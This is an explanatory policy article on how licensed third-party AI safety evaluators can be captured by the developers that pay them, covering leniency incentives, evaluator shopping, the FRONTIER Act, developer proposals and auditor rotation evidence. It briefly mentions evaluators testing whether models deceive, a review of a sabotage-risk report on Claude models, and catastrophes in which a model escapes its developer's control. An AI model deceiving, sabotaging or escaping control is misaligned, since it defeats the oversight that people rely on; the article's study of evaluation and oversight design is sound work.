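# Safeguards against capture in the licensing of AI evaluators

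## How a licensed evaluator can be captured

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or judges its safety practices. Several proposals from 2026 would have government license private evaluators to decide whether the companies that build the most capable models adequately manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Bills in the United States call these licensed evaluators independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

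A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator gives that evaluator a reason to be lenient. Both the problem and most of the proposed remedies are much older than AI. Evaluators could be required to hand over each client after a few years. Someone other than the developer could choose and pay them. A second team could repeat a sample of their tests, the public could see their findings, and the licensing body could withdraw licences for leniency. A government could also shield that body from political and commercial pressure, or run its own evaluator.

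### What evaluators do and what a licence adds

The field of frontier model evaluation is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it in January 2026 as a few specialised private groups, typically non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, plus government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Together they probably employed a few hundred people full-time. Most of their work measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Increasingly, they also look at whether a model tends to deceive. Some groups test a model's safeguards by attacking them. Occasionally, an evaluator also checks a developer's reasoning. METR, for example, reviewed the methods and evidence behind a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models.

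Evaluators do nearly all their work under private contracts that each developer negotiates separately. The developer decides what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator rarely gets more than a few weeks and often gets only days.

Licensing can make hiring an evaluator compulsory, and it puts evaluators under the oversight of a public body. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a model in which government sets the result it wants and licenses only evaluators that can show they deliver it. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.) Each developer must hire a licensed evaluator but may choose which one, and may switch. In this model, evaluators compete on cost and efficiency rather than strictness, because each must meet the same public standard to keep its licence.

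That last step holds only while the licensing authority can tell how strict an evaluator's tests are. Hadfield and Clark's example shows how hard this could be. An expert group would license companies to test whether a model helps non-state actors produce bioterror toxins, and would itself judge, case by case, what counts as "high confidence" that it does not. If the group cannot tell a searching test from a shallow one, evaluators can also undercut each other by testing less strictly. Hadfield and Clark warn of evaluators that "skimp on performance to win the business of targets".

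### Capture, leniency and evaluator shopping

Capture occurs when an evaluator, or the authority above it, serves those it judges instead of the public. It tends to produce leniency, which means passing something that a competent and disinterested evaluator would not, or rating it too favourably. An evaluator may also be lenient because it is rushed or unskilled. A captured evaluator does no visible harm while its client's models happen to be safe.

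*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. An evaluator can therefore be lenient by concealing a problem it found or by not looking hard enough to find one, and the second is much harder to prove afterwards.

Evaluator shopping is a developer's search for the evaluator likely to demand the least and rate most generously. It can work even when every evaluator is honest. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, a paper on the bond market, starts from the fact that the company issuing a bond pays for its ratings and can choose which ones to publish. Suppose three honest evaluators each have a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer confidentially hires all three to evaluate an unsafe model and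 publishes only the best result, it will get a pass about 49% of the time.

### Where the pull comes from

The most obvious pressure on an evaluator is the fee its client pays. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was auditing work it had helped design, and it badly wanted to keep the client.

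A contract can forbid payment by result, which prevents the crudest form of capture. But an evaluator that expects a developer to come back every year has the same reason to please it whether or not this year's fee is fixed in advance. The small size of the market makes this dependence worse. Accountants commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that evaluators could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with four equal clients, for example, draws 25% of its income from each.

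Developers can influence evaluators through access as well as money. They decide who gets to test unreleased models, and with what permissions, so even a charity that takes no money from them could lose access by publishing an awkward finding. For a research group, early access may matter more than the fee.

Evaluators can also be captured through their staff. They recruit from the same small pool as developers, and many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies under evaluation. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to be remembered there for a hostile report. Hadfield and Clark count movement in the other direction as an advantage, since engineers who leave a developer bring knowledge of its systems that evaluators need. They are probably right, but staff moving between developers and evaluators also spread a shared outlook. People with the same training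 and friends tend to find the same risks plausible and the same safeguards sufficient, so an evaluator can be lenient in good faith.

A last motive is saving money. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) describes a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, the cattle disease. The government had to recall the meat of 26,000 animals. The laboratory mainly wanted to cut its costs. The producers knew that its procedures were sloppy, and they didn't need to bribe it because poor testing suited both sides.

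### Capture of the licensing authority

If a developer can win over the authority that licenses evaluators, it does not need to win over its own evaluator. The authority does not bill the developer, so influence comes through other channels. Hadfield and Clark list campaign money, lobbying, overlapping professional networks and reliance on information that the industry supplies. Evaluators also have an interest in influencing the authority, because they depend on it for their licences and most would prefer it to be undemanding.

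An authority can also fail without being captured. Hadfield and Clark describe the US aviation regulator's oversight before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as badly underfunded. An evaluator considering a lenient report would see little difference between an authority that lacks the staff to notice and one that prefers not to notice.

Most of the experience with these problems comes from three older systems. The closest parallel is company auditing, in which a company hires and pays its own auditor. Since the Enron scandal, the auditors of companies listed in the United States have been overseen by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB sets standards, registers audit firms, inspects their work and can bar them. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, usually for a fee from the borrower, and are supervised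 by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hadfield and Clark trace the agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis to protection from liability and a lack of formal government oversight, though in 2006 Congress had given the SEC power to register and examine them. State medical boards license individual doctors and can suspend or revoke their licenses. These boards resemble the licensing authority more than the evaluator, and because doctors usually hold most of the seats, they show what happens when licensees help run the body that disciplines them.

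### When an honest report pays

A small calculation ties the pressures to the remedies. Suppose an evaluator has found a problem and must choose between reporting it and writing a lenient report. Four quantities matter:

- *b* is the gain from a lenient report. Most of it is the profit the evaluator expects from keeping this client, plus anything it saves by testing less.
- *p* is the chance of exposure, meaning that the leniency comes to light and the authority acts on it.
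- *V* is the future profit the licence is worth, apart from the gain already counted in *b*.
- *F* is the fine for a lenient report.

An honest evaluator gives up *b* and keeps *V*. A lenient one pockets *b* and then takes its chances: with probability 1 − *p* it keeps *V*, and with probability *p* it loses *V* and pays *F*. Its expected return is *b* + (1 − *p*)*V* − *pF*. Honesty does at least as well when *V* is no smaller than that sum, which simplifies to:

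*p* × (*V* + *F*) ≥ *b*

An evaluator that holds a licence worth 40 million and faces no fine risks only the licence if it is dishonest. If a client is worth 8 million, the chance of exposure must be at least 8/40, or 20%, to make dishonesty unprofitable. If a rotation rule leaves only 2 million to be earned from that client, 5% is enough. A client worth 20 million requires 50%. If a client is worth more than 40 million, even certain exposure would cost the evaluator less than the client brings in. A fine of 40 million would halve all these percentages, provided the evaluator could pay it, which an organisation with twenty employees probably could not.

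In these figures, *b* is money the evaluator keeps after exposure. If exposure comes early enough that the evaluator also loses the client's fees, the first threshold falls from 20% to about 17% and the third from 50% to 33%, but the cases stay in the same order.

*p* is the chance that a re-test catches a lenient report, multiplied by the chance that the authority then revokes the licence. If re-tests catch half of all lenient reports and the authority revokes the licence in two of every five cases caught, *p* is 20%. If the authority never revokes, *p* is zero however good the re-tests are. Capturing the authority can therefore undermine an evaluator's honesty without anyone approaching the evaluator.

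Each safeguard acts mainly on one of the terms.

| Safeguard | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | *b* | Cuts the years of fees still to come from one client |
| Outside assignment and payment | *b* | Takes the next contract out of the developer's hands |
| Re-testing | *p* | Gives a second team a chance to find what the first passed over |
| Public disclosure | *p*, sometimes *V* | Lets outsiders spot weak work, and may bring business to evaluators with good records |
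| Revocation for leniency | *V* | Puts the licence's whole future value at stake |
| Fines | *F* | Add a loss on top of the licence |
| Independent licensing authority | *p* | Makes it likelier that punishment follows detection |
| Public evaluator | *p*, sometimes *b* | Supplies a result to compare with, or replaces the paid evaluator |

Of the four terms, AI evaluation looks weakest on *p* compared with the older systems. Bankruptcies expose bad audits and defaults expose bad ratings, often enough to keep auditors and rating agencies nervous. But even a very negligent AI evaluation may never be followed by a catastrophe. Suppose a lenient report leaves in place a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, and only the disaster would reveal the leniency. Then *p* is 0.1%, and a licence worth 40 million deters leniency only for clients worth 40,000 or less. Someone therefore has to look for lenient reports,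 because events will not expose them in time.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator weighs *b* against the possible penalty. An evaluator whose staff sincerely share the developer's view of the risks does not do this, so a bigger penalty will not make it stricter. A re-test by people with a different outlook might still catch its mistakes.

### What economic theory adds

Economists have worked out versions of this condition since the early 1980s, mostly to study whether reputation can keep an evaluator honest without a regulator.

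DeAngelo's answer for auditors was based on future fees, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) retraces the argument. Auditing a new client costs more in the first year, while the auditor learns how the company works. Firms competing for the client therefore bid below cost, a practice known as low-balling, and recover the loss through higher profits later. The auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage over the auditor, so they belong in *b*. But an auditor that cheats for one client also risks losing its others. The profits from all of them together belong in *V* and act as what DeAngelo called a "collateral bond". A large firm with many clients has a larger bond, so it should be more independent than a small one.

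Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, objecting that nobody had shown the learning curve was real and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach was vague. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) later examined how auditors treat clients that are large relative to the local office. Among companies in possible distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive, and larger clients in general had less room to flatter their earnings. If fees decided how auditors report, the opposite should have happened. The paper's explanation is that auditors protect their reputations. In terms of the condition, a big client raises *b*, but its collapse would also be more conspicuous and more expensive, so *p* and the potential loss can rise too.

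Strausz asks what it takes for reputation alone to prevent capture. In his model a series of sellers each offer one item, whose quality lies between 0 and 1 and which only the seller can see. A certifier can test the item and announce the result for a fee, or it can sell a top grade for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after the purchase and never again trust a certifier that lied. Exposure is therefore certain and there is no fine, which makes this the condition above with *p* = 1 and *F* = 0. Written with *f* for the fee, *c* for the cost of a test, δ for today's value of one unit of next period's profit, and λ for what one unit of bribe is worth to the certifier, honesty holds when:

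δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2*f*)(*f* − *c*) ≥ λ(1 − *f*)

The left side is the discounted profit from staying honest. At a fee of *f*, a share 1 − 2*f* of sellers buy a certificate, and the profit on each is *f* − *c*. The right side is the most tempting bribe. A seller of poor goods can get a price of 1 with a false top grade but only *f* without a certificate, so it will pay up to 1 − *f* for the false grade. λ is below 1 when the bribe has to be indirect, as with the consulting contracts that Andersen allegedly received in return for favourable audits.

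Strausz finds that honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, because a low fee leaves the certifier little future income to lose. Raising the fee above the monopolist's choice can help only slightly. With free tests and a bribe worth its full value, a monopolist would charge 0.25 and stay honest if the discount factor δ is at least 0.857. The fee that best supports honesty, about 0.29, lowers that minimum only to 0.854.

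The second and more important result is that honesty is easier to sustain when one certifier does all the work. If two certifiers split the same market at a fee of 0.25, each has half as much future profit at risk but is offered the same bribe, so the minimum δ rises to about 0.92. Designers of evaluator licensing, however, mostly want several evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call for a broad pool, and Hadfield and Clark want competition partly because an authority cannot plausibly threaten to close the only evaluator. Adding evaluators reduces *V* for each of them, but having too few reduces *p* because the authority will hesitate to revoke a license. Since there are only a few frontier developers to divide among evaluators, a licensing scheme could end up with both problems.

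Sarbanes–Oxley separated auditing from consulting to reduce conflicts of interest. Strausz argues that this may make capture more tempting, because it takes away profits that an honest auditor could look forward to. That would be right if the consulting income came mainly from other clients. But Andersen's $27 million in consulting income came from Enron itself, the client it had reason to indulge, and removing that money also shrinks *b*. Whether such a ban helps depends on whether *b* or the honest auditor's expected profits fall further.

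In later work on the same kind of market, *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner argue that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by revealing less precise information, because coarse disclosure limits the feasible bribes. This is in tension with the case for publishing everything an evaluator finds. But their argument concerns how finely a certifier grades, and an authority could still demand the full working behind a coarse public verdict.

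The most discouraging result comes from credit ratings, where agencies accused of laxity before the 2008 crisis replied that they would never risk their reputations that way. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested that defence in a formal model and found that it holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax. Once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time, so a spotless record is no reassurance. The paper also shows that, other things equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose over the preceding eight years, which fits the model but does not prove it. The parallel with AI is still close, because a specialist evaluator paid entirely by a few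 frontier developers has no other income to keep it strict.

The value of a reputation also changes over time. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro model rating agencies for which this value depends on fee income, default risk and the market for analysts, and find that inaccurate ratings are more likely in booms. Frontier AI has had high fees at stake and fierce competition for staff for years.

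A licensed evaluator can also be captured because it needs the good opinion of the developers that hire it. After a procedural mistake, the rating agency Standard & Poor's lost access to a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Baghai and Becker found in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that it then eased its standards compared with other agencies, and that issuers partly returned to it. Its recovery depended on these issuers, the companies whose securities it rated. After a scandal, an evaluator hired by developers would likewise have to win back the companies it evaluates, unless the authority had already taken its licence.

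## The proposals to license AI evaluators

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI goes back to 2019, when Hadfield and Clark circulated the first version of their paper. They wanted to solve two problems. Legislators are too slow to turn broad aims into technical requirements for a technology that changes every few months. Industry standards bodies are quicker, but they let private experts settle questions that voters should control, such as how much danger to accept in exchange for a useful product. In the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, government sets the required outcome, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and licensed private regulators choose the methods for achieving it.

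These private regulators could do more than test. For instance, a bank regulator might build its own machine-learning tools and require its clients to let it sample their transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would ever build such tools.

The threat to revoke the licence of a private regulator that fails to achieve the required outcome must be credible. Hadfield and Clark say this requires enough private regulators to take on a closed firm's clients, easy switching between regulators, and perhaps a cap on any one regulator's market share. But easy switching also lets developers leave an evaluator because it is strict. The cap is also poorly suited to frontier AI. If four developers of equal size buy evaluations and no evaluator may hold more than 40% of the market, each evaluator can have only one client and depends on it completely.

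### Which developers would need an evaluator

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, turns much of this idea into a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Four other members joined them, giving it three sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text shows in detail how licensing could work.

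It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the one below:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A *large frontier developer* also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check that it follows the framework.
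- A *very large frontier developer* had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Only this tier must hire a licensed IVO.

A company that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were. The licensing authority, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This restriction is odd because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may well fall.

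The yearly auditor, which needs no licence, checks whether a developer has followed its own rules, while the IVO judges whether those rules and the developer's safeguards are good enough.

### The standard an IVO would apply

The test is whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Under the Act, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed materially to the incident in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

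This standard gives a lenient evaluator wide discretion. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would expect an annual loss of $100 million and pass the model, while one that puts it at 1 in 50 would expect a loss of $20 billion and fail it. Because there is so little evidence to decide between the two estimates, it would be hard to prove that the first IVO was being lenient.

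Weighing benefits against catastrophe is also the kind of choice that Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make. The bill leaves most of that choice to a private firm that the developer hires. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the range of defensible answers, but the bill doesn't specify how strict they must be.

### Getting a licence and a client

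An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The FRONTIER Act requires the plan to cover:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to judge a developer
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep up with changes in AI
- any subcontractors it means to use
- the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work.

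Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts would advise on these decisions. The provision on subcontractors could let small specialist groups test for one type of risk without taking on a whole assessment. They would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO that hired them.

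The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry but doesn't define independence. The Under Secretary must write rules under which IVOs report where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to developers. But an IVO's clients are by definition very large AI developers, so an IVO with no other business would get all its income from the AI industry.

The developer chooses its IVO, and the bill does not provide for rotation or for assignment by anyone else. The bill does not specify who pays the IVO, but presumably the developer would, since no other source of money is provided. For the yearly auditor, the bill bans the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bans any payment that depends on the result. The section on IVOs contains neither ban, although the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules could impose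 both. The Under Secretary might also try to introduce rotation under a general power to make rules needed for the licensing system, but a developer that wanted to keep its evaluator could argue in court that Congress had left the choice to the developer.

The text also puts no limit on dismissals. A developer could replace its IVO after a critical report, and the Under Secretary might learn of the change only by seeing a different IVO named on the next report. Companies listed in the United States, by contrast, must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the former auditor.

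The timetable could leave developers with little choice at first. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, and the duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. Even if the first such licence were issued on the day the rules were due, developers would have about 18 months from the bill becoming law before they needed an evaluator. But a single licensed IVO would start the one-year period for every developer. If few others followed, the Under Secretary would be reluctant to close any, a situation Hadfield and Clark's conditions are meant to avoid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence.

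### The reporting cycle

Once hired, the IVO can ask for access to any unredacted records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. A developer that withholds access faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. This would remove much of the influence developers now have through their control of access. Developers can still impose security and confidentiality rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine.

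The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report sets out the scope and methods of the assessment, judges the developer's framework and safeguards, lists any failures and recommends corrections. The lead assessor signs it and certifies that it is accurate, that nothing material is missing and that the IVO has no conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act then prescribes a sequence of steps:

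1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer writes to the IVO about what it has done, or will do, to make the corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

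If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result.

The first step blocks one form of evaluator shopping. A developer could not secretly hire three licensed IVOs and reveal only the most favorable report, because the Under Secretary would also receive every report. The developer could still interview several evaluators before hiring one and press that evaluator to soften a draft.

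An unfavorable report would not by itself keep a model off the market. The bill sets no penalty for refusing a recommended correction, although the Under Secretary's rules may make some corrections compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. In other cases, the developer mainly risks embarrassment. These limited consequences weaken the safety regime, but they also make a lenient report less valuable to the developer, which reduces the pressure on the evaluator to write one. A bill that let evaluators stop a release would need stronger protection against capture than this one.

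### What an IVO would risk

An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, but the civil penalties in this part of the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers. IVOs also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so victims could not recover damages for carelessness or lost property.

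Without immunity there might be no applicants, because a firm with 20 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer. But Hadfield and Clark partly attribute the failure of the credit rating agencies to protection from liability. In terms of the earlier calculation, *F* is close to zero under this bill, so almost all the deterrence has to come from the chance of losing the licence. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after certain findings, including some that concern unsafe models.

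### What the developers propose

Anthropic (2026), which has an interest in the rules as a developer, published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The framework would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations to train (a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. Each would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly, starting within six months. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report and publish its own view of how dangerous the models are.

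Anthropic recommends requiring evaluators to certify their independence and disclose their funding, shareholdings and jobs. It more tentatively suggests bigger changes, in which governments could license evaluators, pool their funding, rate them, and assign the best ones to developers at random. A public agency might eventually replace the evaluators.

One of its suggestions has no counterpart in the FRONTIER Act. If an evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough, or had too little time or access, a government agency could treat that as a violation by the *developer* and seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models. This would make evaluator shopping risky for developers and give them a reason to hire evaluators whose independence nobody could question, provided that the agency could recognise a poor evaluation.

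| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | None | None |
| Outside assignment | None | Random assignment, as an option |
| Outside payment | None | Government or pooled funding |
| Re-testing | When the Under Secretary orders it | No specific rule |
| Public disclosure | Developer publishes a redacted report | Evaluator publishes its own review |
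| Revocation for leniency | Required after certain findings | No rule, since licensing is only an idea to explore |
| Penalty for weak evaluation | No fine for the IVO | Possible fine or release ban for the developer |
| Public evaluator | None | Could supplement or replace private ones |

Anthropic's framework goes further than the bill in several rows, but presents most of these additions as options. Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules. It already publishes risk reports and has had METR review one, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. This advantage doesn't make the proposals wrong, and several of them would make Anthropic's own evaluators harder to influence.

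OpenAI has supported outside checks in more general terms. It and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In late November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. Someone would have to check whether developers met such standards, and OpenAI, like any other developer, has an interest in choosing who does.

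Some people who used to oppose government regulation also support private evaluators. Hadfield and Clark cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry and in 2024 endorsed a regulatory market in AI testing companies. A developer that expects some form of regulation is likely to be more comfortable with a private evaluator it chooses than with a government inspector.

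Proposals from outside the industry focus more on who selects the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests run by developers or by vendors they pick. The federation, a policy non-profit, wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### The states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States have made less progress on licensing evaluators. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Virginia has chosen to study the idea.

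California's SB 813, which failed, would have let developers seek certification from approved private bodies and use the certificate as a defence if someone sued them over harm from their AI. That would have given developers a reason to volunteer, but it would also have made a lenient certificate extremely valuable, since a single one might defeat a very large claim. A newer California bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026).

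How much power states keep to regulate AI has been one of the main disputes in Washington. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A single federal rule spares developers from meeting different requirements in each state, and a weak one also protects them from stricter state requirements.

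The FRONTIER Act's July text was narrower. It barred states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A voluntary state pilot might have survived, because it would place no obligations on developers.

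Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, welcomed the change. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower limits on state law and its auditing provisions, but also asked for improvements. AVERI is a non-profit that Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, so it too has a stake in making audits compulsory.

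### After the November elections

None of the federal bills has become law. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and rival plans followed.

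*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. There was a discussion draft by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on 3 December. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the June draft.

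The proposals differ on who should evaluate AI models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. A developer could not choose its evaluator or withhold the evaluator's fee, though it could still try to influence the agency. The other two bills rely on IVOs. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would also need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. If that approval depended heavily on an IVO's findings, a lenient report could be worth months of sales to the developer, so the MONITOR Act would put more pressure on evaluators than the July text of the FRONTIER Act would.

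All three bills face obstacles to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues say only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties. Obernolte has not put his name to the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan is still talking to him. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

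Developers will start hiring outside auditors well before that. Under the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to engage external safety auditors, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These auditors will be unlicensed. If Congress later creates a licence, they will probably be among the first applicants, and may already have worked for a year or two for the developers they would be licensed to judge.

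## Rotating evaluators

A rotation rule requires an evaluator to hand over a client after a fixed time. Company auditing has had such rules for decades. Supporters argue that an evaluator that has served a client for years grows too comfortable with it and too dependent on future fees. Critics usually object that the evaluator also gets better at the job over time, because it learns where to look.

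The effect of rotation depends heavily on who has to leave. The mildest rule replaces only the person in charge, such as the partner who leads an audit, and lets the firm keep the client. A stricter rule replaces the whole firm. Under alternation, two bodies take turns examining the same company, so neither leaves for good.

| Who changes | What it removes | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
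| The lead person | Personal familiarity with the client's managers | A colleague's fresh look at earlier work | Part of the team's knowledge of the client |
| The whole organisation | Familiarity, and future fees from the client | A successor that may expose earlier errors | Most of that knowledge, and more mistakes at the start |
| Two bodies in turn | Either body's sole control of the client's record | A regular second opinion, and a way to compare the two | Two sets of staff must learn the client, and a lenient body can undo a strict one's findings |

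When the lead person is replaced, whoever picks the successor still wants to keep the client. The organisation's fees stay the same, so *b*, the gain from a lenient report, barely changes.

Removing the whole organisation after a fixed term reduces *b*, but only slightly at the start of the term and most at the end. Suppose an evaluator has a licence worth 40 million, faces no fine and earns 2 million of profit a year from a client. Under a five-year limit, it still has four years of profit, or 8 million, to lose when it writes its first annual report, so the chance of exposure must be at least 20% to keep it honest. That figure falls to 15% for the second report, 10% for the third, 5% for the fourth and zero for the fifth, when the client has no more contracts to offer. The limit does nothing about the money an evaluator can save by testing less, or about staff who hope for a job with the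 developer.

### Changing the partner

Sarbanes–Oxley requires the lead partner on a US-listed company's audit to leave that audit after five years and stay off it for another five. The same applies to the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work. The accounting profession's own earlier rule allowed seven years and required only two years off.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, tested the five-year rule with confidential PCAOB records. They followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. Lead partners changed 3,852 times in that period, and 62% of those changes were compulsory. To see whether audits got worse as partners approached their fifth year, they used many measures of quality, including later corrections to the accounts, warnings about weak internal controls, faults found by PCAOB inspectors, and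 accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on estimates instead of cash.

Almost none of the measures changed after a new partner arrived. The tests could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a client's assets, so the sample was large enough to reveal a modest decline. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after the new partner arrived. This suggests that new partners found old errors, but the other measures gave that explanation little support.

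The handovers still burdened audit firms. Hours rose and fees fell in a new partner's first year, and both trends reversed over the next four. Gipper and colleagues think the firms put in extra effort to prevent mistakes a newcomer would otherwise make. For large and complicated clients, firms often named the successor well in advance and had the new partner "shadow" the old one. Partner hours on these audits were higher in the year before the handover, and the new partner needed no extra hours afterwards. The published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, adds that the transition was more disruptive when several team members were new to the client at once.

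Every partner in the study worked under the five-year limit, so the results don't show that partner rotation is a waste of effort. Nobody could observe a partner in year 12. Quality may have held up because the limit ends each partner's tenure before familiarity does much harm, which is one of the explanations that Gipper and colleagues offer.

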